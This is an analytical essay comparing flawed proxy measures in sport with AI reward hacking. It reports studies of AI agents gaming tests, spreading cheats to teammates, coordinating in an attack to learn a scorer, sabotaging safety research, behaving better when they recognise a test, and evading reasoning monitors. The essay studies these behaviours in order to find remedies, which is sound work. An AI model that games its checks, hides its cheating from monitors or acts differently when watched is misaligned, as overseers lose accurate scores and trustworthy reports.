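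Cheating also spreads between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in a shared record of their teammates' work, 94 percent also cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat later cheated on 70 percent of new problems with an empty record, compared with 32 percent for agents who had not. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone may therefore be too low for agents that work in teams.

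According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how a benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

Learning to cheat on tests may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers described an experiment in which they gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks that allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research, which nobody had trained it to do. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some longer tasks that it carried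 out on its own. Because the researchers deliberately made cheating easy to learn, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does in normal training. Anthropic published further research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to Faisal.

### Test scores as targets

Developers and customers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, so a benchmark score is both a proxy for ability and a target. If a model has seen the questions in training, its score overstates its ability. This can happen by accident, because people post benchmark questions and answers online and developers collect training text from the internet.

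The size of the error depends on how many questions leaked. If a model can solve 60 percent of new problems and has memorized the answers to a fifth of a benchmark, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68 percent. A model that can solve 68 percent of new problems and has memorized nothing would get the same score. Testing both on new questions of the same difficulty would show the difference. Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote such questions in 2024 for a popular benchmark of school mathematics. Several families of models did worse on the new questions, while the leading models did about as well on both sets. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good.

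An agent can also find the answer during the test itself. The US standards agency NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates. For example, an agent with internet access might look up a published solution to a software problem. The score can then be worthless even if the questions are new to the model. METR removes successful cheating from its reported results, and AISI has people read its test records for the same reason. This takes time and works only as long as the reviewers can recognize cheating.

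A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than in normal use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model often could, with a c-statistic of 0.83 compared with 0.92 for people. That result doesn't show that the model would behave differently when it recognized a test. But METR suspects that its own scenarios about important research were contrived enough for o3 to recognize them as artificial, so it can't rule out that o3 would have behaved differently if the stakes had seemed real.

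A model's ability to recognize tests could make its safety score misleading, and choosing models by that score could make the problem worse. In an invented example, a model cheats in 30 percent of its real work and of the tests it doesn't recognize, but in only 2 percent of the tests it does recognize. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, its measured cheating rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 percent. A new version that recognizes every test would score 2 percent, even if it cheated just as often in real work. A developer who released the version with the lowest measured rate would therefore choose the one that was better at recognizing tests.

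### What has reduced these failures

The simplest remedy for overoptimization is to stop in time, which requires a better measure than the one used in training. Yang and colleagues paid about 20 times as much per word for their stronger judge, but they needed it only every 20 steps. They also tested a second remedy, which was to drop a random 30 to 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single trick would earn a reward every time. The results for their largest model, with half the criteria dropped, were:

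| Benchmark and method | Stronger judge's highest score | Average over steps 400 to 600 | Average gap to the training judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medical, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. Peak scores hardly changed, so a developer who kept the peak version would have done about as well without dropping criteria, and much better than one who dropped criteria and trained to step 600. Dropping criteria is therefore most useful to developers who can't afford a stronger judge.

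A third option is to collect new human comparisons as the model changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao's team calculated that dividing the same distance *d* into *k* rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds β*d* log *k* to the true reward. With the invented constants used earlier for reinforcement learning, four rounds raise the true reward from 1.36 to 3.24 at the same distance. This estimate is probably optimistic because it assumes every new reward model is as good as the first, and the formula has to fail once the rounds become very short. Collecting new comparisons also does not correct people's own errors.

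METR warns against punishing a model whenever a second model, acting as a monitor, catches it cheating, because training then rewards any cheating the monitor misses. It cites research in which models under strong pressure learned to get around the monitor and kept cheating. METR prefers to use the monitor to find loopholes and then fix the scoring program, which removes the reward for cheating without teaching the model to hide it.

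Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have had mixed results. In a 2025 pilot with OpenAI, METR confirmed that such a monitor could identify o3's plans to cheat. A year later, AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. When asked afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

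In the November 2025 Anthropic experiment, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to cheat. One explanation is that a model which cheats with permission does not learn to see itself as dishonest. The method limits the side effects of a flawed reward, but developers still have to repair the reward.

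Newer models seem to cheat less. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, while Google's Gemini 4 models all cheated in between 8.0 and 19.5 percent. It's unclear from these results which changes in training were responsible, and the newer models may simply be better at recognizing tests.

Anthropic reached a similarly cautious conclusion after studying cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It found that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common from one released model to the next, and it tentatively credits changes to the training tasks. But its pre-release checks had not revealed how severe the problem was. The company has since added tests, including a hacking task with no permitted solution, much like the one the UK institute created by accident.

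## What the sports cases imply for reward design and evaluation

AI researchers worry most about scores that work at first and then fail when a system optimizes them hard. Only one of the six sporting cases, the pursuit of low body weight, looks much like this. The table describes all six cases using the four questions about proxy, target, pressure and outcome.

| Case | Proxy | Target, and whose | Who pushed, and how hard | What happened to the target | Kind of failure |
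|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload ratio | Last week's load divided by the four-week average | Fewer injuries, for clubs and players | Club staff and software, moderately | No clear benefit or harm in one randomized trial | Invalid proxy |
| Injury prediction | A screening result or a model's risk score | Fewer injuries, for clubs and players | Medical staff, lightly | Unknown: forecasts were weak on new players, and no trial shows that acting on them helps | Unproven intervention |
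| Resting players | Games or minutes played, kept low | A fit star in the playoffs (team), a long career (player) | Coaches, fairly hard, until the league pushed back | No fewer injuries, in observational data that could hide a benefit | Unproven intervention |
| Pitching | Speed, spin and movement | Outs (club), a long career (pitcher) | Clubs and pitchers, very hard, because jobs depend on it | More outs and probably more torn ligaments, in observational and laboratory studies | Omitted cost |
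| Body weight | Weight or body fat | Fast times and good health, for the runner | Coaches, hard, often on young athletes | Slower times and disrupted hormones, in small studies of underfuelled athletes | Overshoot |
| Wearable scores | Readiness, recovery or sleep score | Faster racing and better sleep, for the user | Mostly the users themselves, lightly | No loss of speed shown, though bad scores can make people feel worse | Unproven intervention |

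"Unproven intervention" means that people act on a number without good evidence that the action helps. "Overshoot" is what AI researchers call overoptimization. The cases don't fit these labels exactly. The body-weight studies measured underfuelling, not the effect of a weight target, and one of the knee tests used to predict injuries was also an invalid proxy.

Impellizzeri's data came from 2013 to 2016, mostly before the workload ratio became popular, and the ratio separated injured from uninjured players little better than guessing. Goodhart's law doesn't explain this, because the ratio predicted injuries poorly before anyone optimized it. A reward model trained on too few human comparisons is also inaccurate from the start, so stopping policy training early won't fix it.

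### Test a measure by acting on it

By 2016 the workload ratio had support from association studies in several sports and from the IOC's expert group. The first randomized trial of using the ratio to plan training did not appear until 2020, and it found no clear benefit.

AI developers take a similar risk when they test an automatic checker on a fixed set of answers and then train a model against it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these checkers, the programs or AI judges that decide whether a model's answer earns a reward. Almost all the error rates it collects were measured on fixed answers, but a model's answers change during training. One checker rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a stronger one.

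An error rate can also mislead a developer about which checker is safer. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and the model still reached 72 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76 percent when all the rewards were correct. In another study, on arithmetic problems, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to write the word, and its final accuracy was 0.6 percent instead of 85.6 percent. The second checker would probably have had a far lower error rate on ordinary answers, because they rarely contain that word.

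A model can learn to trigger a predictable error, but it can't make a random one more likely. Training still tolerates only so many random errors, and a different model collapsed when researchers reversed 30 percent of the rewards. Gupta and Joshi also caution that nobody has directly measured how far fixed tests understate the errors a model can exploit. Still, a short training run followed by a careful reading of the answers costs little and is much easier to arrange than a trial in 34 football teams.

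### Replace a part with noise

When Impellizzeri and colleagues replaced each player's real chronic load with random numbers, the acute:chronic workload ratio still appeared to be linked to injury. They also point out that researchers had proposed versions with different time windows, weightings and denominators, and reported that all of them worked. One would expect this if the denominator hardly matters.

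In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, using random rewards. Its benchmark score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards, so about three quarters of the gain did not require correct rewards. They attribute this to a detail of the training algorithm that amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. The model often reasoned by writing code without running it, and the share of answers that did so rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent during training.

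Random rewards often failed to help models from other families. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of one model, the second from slightly later in its training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. Over 16 paired runs on answers written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Since the data and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models. Mao's team also saw gains on newly generated problems, which counts against some researchers' suspicion that the gains came from test questions leaking into the training text.

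A noise test can therefore show that a part contributed little in one setting, but not that it is useless. A developer who tried random rewards only on Qwen might conclude that correct ones hardly matter. The noise test in sport has the same weakness, because it used data on only 70 injuries at one club.

A gentler test changes only features of an answer that should not affect its score, such as wording. One model trained against a scorer that marks individual reasoning steps lost 43 percent of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its answers, evidently because the scorer had been rewarding their wording.

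### Keep one outcome that earns nobody anything

Surgery counts are a better measure of pitchers' elbow injuries than injured-list counts, because clubs use the injured list to manage their rosters but don't order surgery for that purpose. AI developers can keep a similar measure by keeping some test results out of training.

In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, a model learned to write programs against automatic tests that let some faulty ones through. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on separate problems differed by only 0.20. A similar gap can appear without retraining the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a system whose written instructions were repeatedly revised to satisfy an AI judge. After one revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the judge approved 80.0 percent of the explanations, up from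 23.1 percent, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve. The paper advises developers to report the proxy and the independent result separately, since the difference between them depends on the units of each.

An outcome like this is useful only while no reward depends on it, and institutions find it hard not to reward people for doing well on a good measure. Manheim gives the example of a reading check for first-year pupils in British schools. It was meant to find children at risk of reading problems, but it soon became a way of grading teachers and schools.

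Measured cheating rates could also become unreliable once developers optimize for them. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures how often AI agents game their tasks, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis now corrects its coding scores for gaming. This gives developers a reason to train models that cheat less, but it also rewards any developer whose models cheat in ways the testers miss.

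### What the score leaves out

Limits on pitch counts may have encouraged pitchers to throw every pitch harder. Footballers have found simpler ways to improve their statistics. *zabaletas law* (2023), a blog post, quotes Rory Smith's book *Expected Goals* on the Manchester City defender Pablo Zabaleta, who sprinted across the field during lulls in play to raise his total distance and sprint count. Another defender, Tal Ben Haim, had a reputation for endless short passes to the teammate beside him, which helped his completion rate. These are only anecdotes, but a sprint during a lull uses energy without helping the team.

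In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply their model to AI. A system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, only some of which the score covers. Let *w* be how much the designer cares about a quality, *r* how much the score rewards it, and λ the degree to which the score, and not the designer's real goal, drives behaviour. The system then acts as if the quality had the weight

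λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the score covers it, and

(1 − λ)*w* if it does not.

Suppose the designer cares equally about style and accuracy, but the score covers only style, with *w* and *r* both equal to 1. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the system divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights. With 100 units of effort, the results are:

| λ | Effort on style | Effort on accuracy | Total quality, compared with the best possible |
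|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 77% |

Relying on an incomplete score does little harm here unless the reliance is heavy. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of limited evaluation, not a bug that developers can fix. That conclusion holds within their model, but their proof shows only that some neglect occurs, not how much.

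They are more persuasive about AI agents that use tools, because each pair of tools may interact in a way that needs its own check. If a tenth of pairs do, 20 tools need 39 checks (20 for the tools and 19 for the pairs), and 100 tools need 595 (100 and 495). A team that writes only one check per tool would then have about half the checks it needs with 20 tools and a sixth with 100.

The model fits Zabaleta better than it fits pitchers. His sprints shifted effort to where the tracking system counted it, whereas pitchers tear ligaments as a by-product of throwing hard. Rewarding pitchers' effort on elbow care would not be enough, and the score would also have to penalize the strain itself.

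Keeping the reward narrow, so that it contains less to get wrong, usually fails to avoid such problems, as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a system takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and the true reward use genuinely different weights, some change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. So if the system is free to adopt any behaviour, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank behaviours as the true reward does and those that reward everything equally. This proves that raising any other proxy can lower the true reward, but not that training will find a behaviour that does so.

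*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small experiment that trained a legal model on a reward for surface features, with no penalty for failing to answer. The model became wordier, used more citations and jargon, and rarely committed to an answer. On 84 test items, the share of responses in the required answer format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounts for the entire fall in accuracy. The few answers it still gave were, if anything, more often right, so the model had probably not lost its legal knowledge.

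### Separate signals or one score

A runner can't tell from a readiness score of 55 whether she slept badly or trained hard, and she can't work it out because the formula is secret. The workload ratio has a published formula, but a change in the ratio still doesn't show which of its two parts changed. *A new statistical approach to training load and injury risk* therefore models acute and chronic load separately, which also avoids the problem that the ratio can't handle a load of zero.

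The nearest AI counterpart is training against several rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a set of plausible rewards, each sufficiently correlated with the true one, so a trick that works on only one of them should score lower.

Extra signals help only if their errors differ. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading AI judges together carry about two effective votes. The usual formula for the worth of *n* equally correlated measurements is

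*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Nine judges worth two votes implies a ρ of about 0.44, and at that correlation even a thousand judges would be worth no more than 2.3 independent ones. Sports statisticians have a comparable check. Franks, D'Amour and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analytics*, ask of each basketball or ice hockey statistic whether it is stable over time, whether it distinguishes between players and whether it adds anything the other statistics lack. A club could ask the last question about most of its dashboard.

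Separate numbers can mislead too. AE Studio's *Balls, Strikes, And Other KPIs* notes that the rate of walks (free bases a pitcher concedes by missing the strike zone) has worsened while teams score fewer runs. A department responsible only for walks could easily reduce them by having pitchers throw slower balls over the plate, but the team would probably concede more runs, so someone has to be responsible for runs as well.

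This lesson applies better to AI testing than to AI training. Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer, so a developer who keeps ten signals apart must still decide how to combine them. Keeping signals separate helps mainly because people can see which ones changed.

### Making a measure harder to game

Manheim's work on metric design comes closest to treating the two fields together. He uses the selection of basketball players to illustrate how measures can be combined, and extends his advice to metrics inside machine-learning algorithms. Most of his strategies have examples in both fields.

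| Strategy | In sport | In AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Finnish researchers hid their training rule from the runners | Gray Swan keeps its test items private | People gradually work out the rule |
| Randomization | None of the six cases used it | Training that drops random rubric criteria | It seems unfair and weakens the link to the goal |
| Diversification | The Finnish rule used three recovery measures | Three judges must agree that an answer meets a criterion | Each added measure can have its own loophole |
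| Choosing or adjusting the measure afterwards | The NBA heard appeals from players who fell short of 65 games | METR removes successful cheating from its results | It can look arbitrary, and feedback comes late |
| Human judgment | Staff ask players how they feel | People read the records of tests | It takes time and invites flattery |
| A limit instead of a maximum | The ratio's range of 0.8 to 1.3 | Stopping training early | The limit can become a target |

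Manheim cites the rules on how long airline crews may work as an example of a limit. Once airlines had to record duty hours, they tried to keep crews as close to the maximum as possible, and some crews may now work more than before. The football software that let coaches use up their permitted workload ratio had much the same effect.

Randomization can discourage a player who thinks the bonus formula is a lottery, but a training program has no sense of fairness. There is also some evidence that randomization works in training, because the model did not learn to exploit the "python" type of loophole when that loophole was rewarded only half the time. Secrecy protects a test much better than it protects a training reward. Nobody told the model that "python" earned points, but it produced many answers, and training reinforced the ones that scored.

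Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining how people will cheat before a measure takes effect. A football club can't hire a thousand players to look for ways to cheat its GPS bonuses, but AI makes a thorough search easier. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that looked for faulty repairs that would still pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems used to compare models. It found one for 18.4 percent of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and for 28.5 percent after repeated attempts.

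### Where the comparison breaks down

Sport and AI rely on proxies for a similar reason. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that the real goal is often too rare to learn from, such as a research breakthrough, or too hard to specify, such as a polite tone. A long career is also too rare, and comes too late, to guide daily training.

Measured targets come under very different pressure in AI training than in sport. An athlete's body adapts over months and limits how hard anyone can push, while an AI training program can try huge numbers of answers and keep whatever scores well, including tricks its developers never imagined. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues more generally that AI probably heightens the risks of optimizing metrics.

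AI developers can also recover from mistakes more easily. A laboratory that finds a bad reward can go back to an earlier copy of the model, while a runner who has lost bone density may never fully regain it. But harm that a released model has done to its users is harder to undo.

Athletes can tell a coach that they are tired or in pain, which is information no formula contains, although they sometimes hide it to keep their place on the team. A model's account of its own behaviour is weaker evidence, since AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

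The largest practical difference between sport and AI training is that training runs can be repeated. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, five of ten runs against the same flawed judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In one of Mao's comparisons, the best run with random rewards lifted a model from 13.5 to 80 percent, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. A club has one season with one squad, the equivalent of a single run, so it can't tell whether its result was typical.

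### Whether sport adds anything

AI researchers don't need the sports cases as evidence about mechanisms. They can repeat an experiment with one change at a time, and independent AI research supports each of the five lessons. The best sporting evidence is one trial that analysed 394 players, plus studies of a few dozen athletes, and the times of ten swimmers are not a sound basis for setting a training penalty.

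But AI experiments mostly study models, and provide much less evidence about the people who choose a measure and then have to defend it. The workload ratio has an unusually complete record of people doing both. The IOC's group recommended a range for the ratio within about a year of the main rugby league study. Impellizzeri and colleagues complain that sports scientists largely ignored decades of warnings from statisticians about ratios.

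After the criticism, some supporters changed the ratio's formula and others changed what they claimed for it. SimpliFaster's *The ACWR*, on a site for coaches, accepts that the ratio does not predict injury but calls it an "extremely effective tool" for monitoring workloads and planning practice, a claim that injury trials cannot refute. The older claim still appears in related research. *Predictive Utility of the Functional Movement Screen and Y-Balance Test*, a review of two movement tests, reports moderately strong evidence linking the ratio with injury.

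The University of Oregon took weight data away from its coaches much faster, within days of a newspaper story. A year earlier, its athletic department had recommended a change but not required one. The physiology was the same in both years, so bad publicity seems to have prompted the decision.

AI rewards are easier to replace than the ratio was, because one developer controls each of them and usually revises it once an exploit is obvious. Public benchmarks are probably closer to the sporting case, because many companies and customers rely on them and a developer with a high score has little reason to point out the flaws. This argument rests on a handful of episodes that are well known because something went wrong, so it can't show how often measurement serves a club well.

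Manheim advises setting a date for reviewing a metric and deciding beforehand what would trigger an earlier review. In 2016 the IOC's group could have said that its recommended range would expire after five years unless a trial supported it. The maintainers of an AI benchmark could announce that they will retire it once leading models score, say, five points lower on new questions of the same difficulty than on the original ones.
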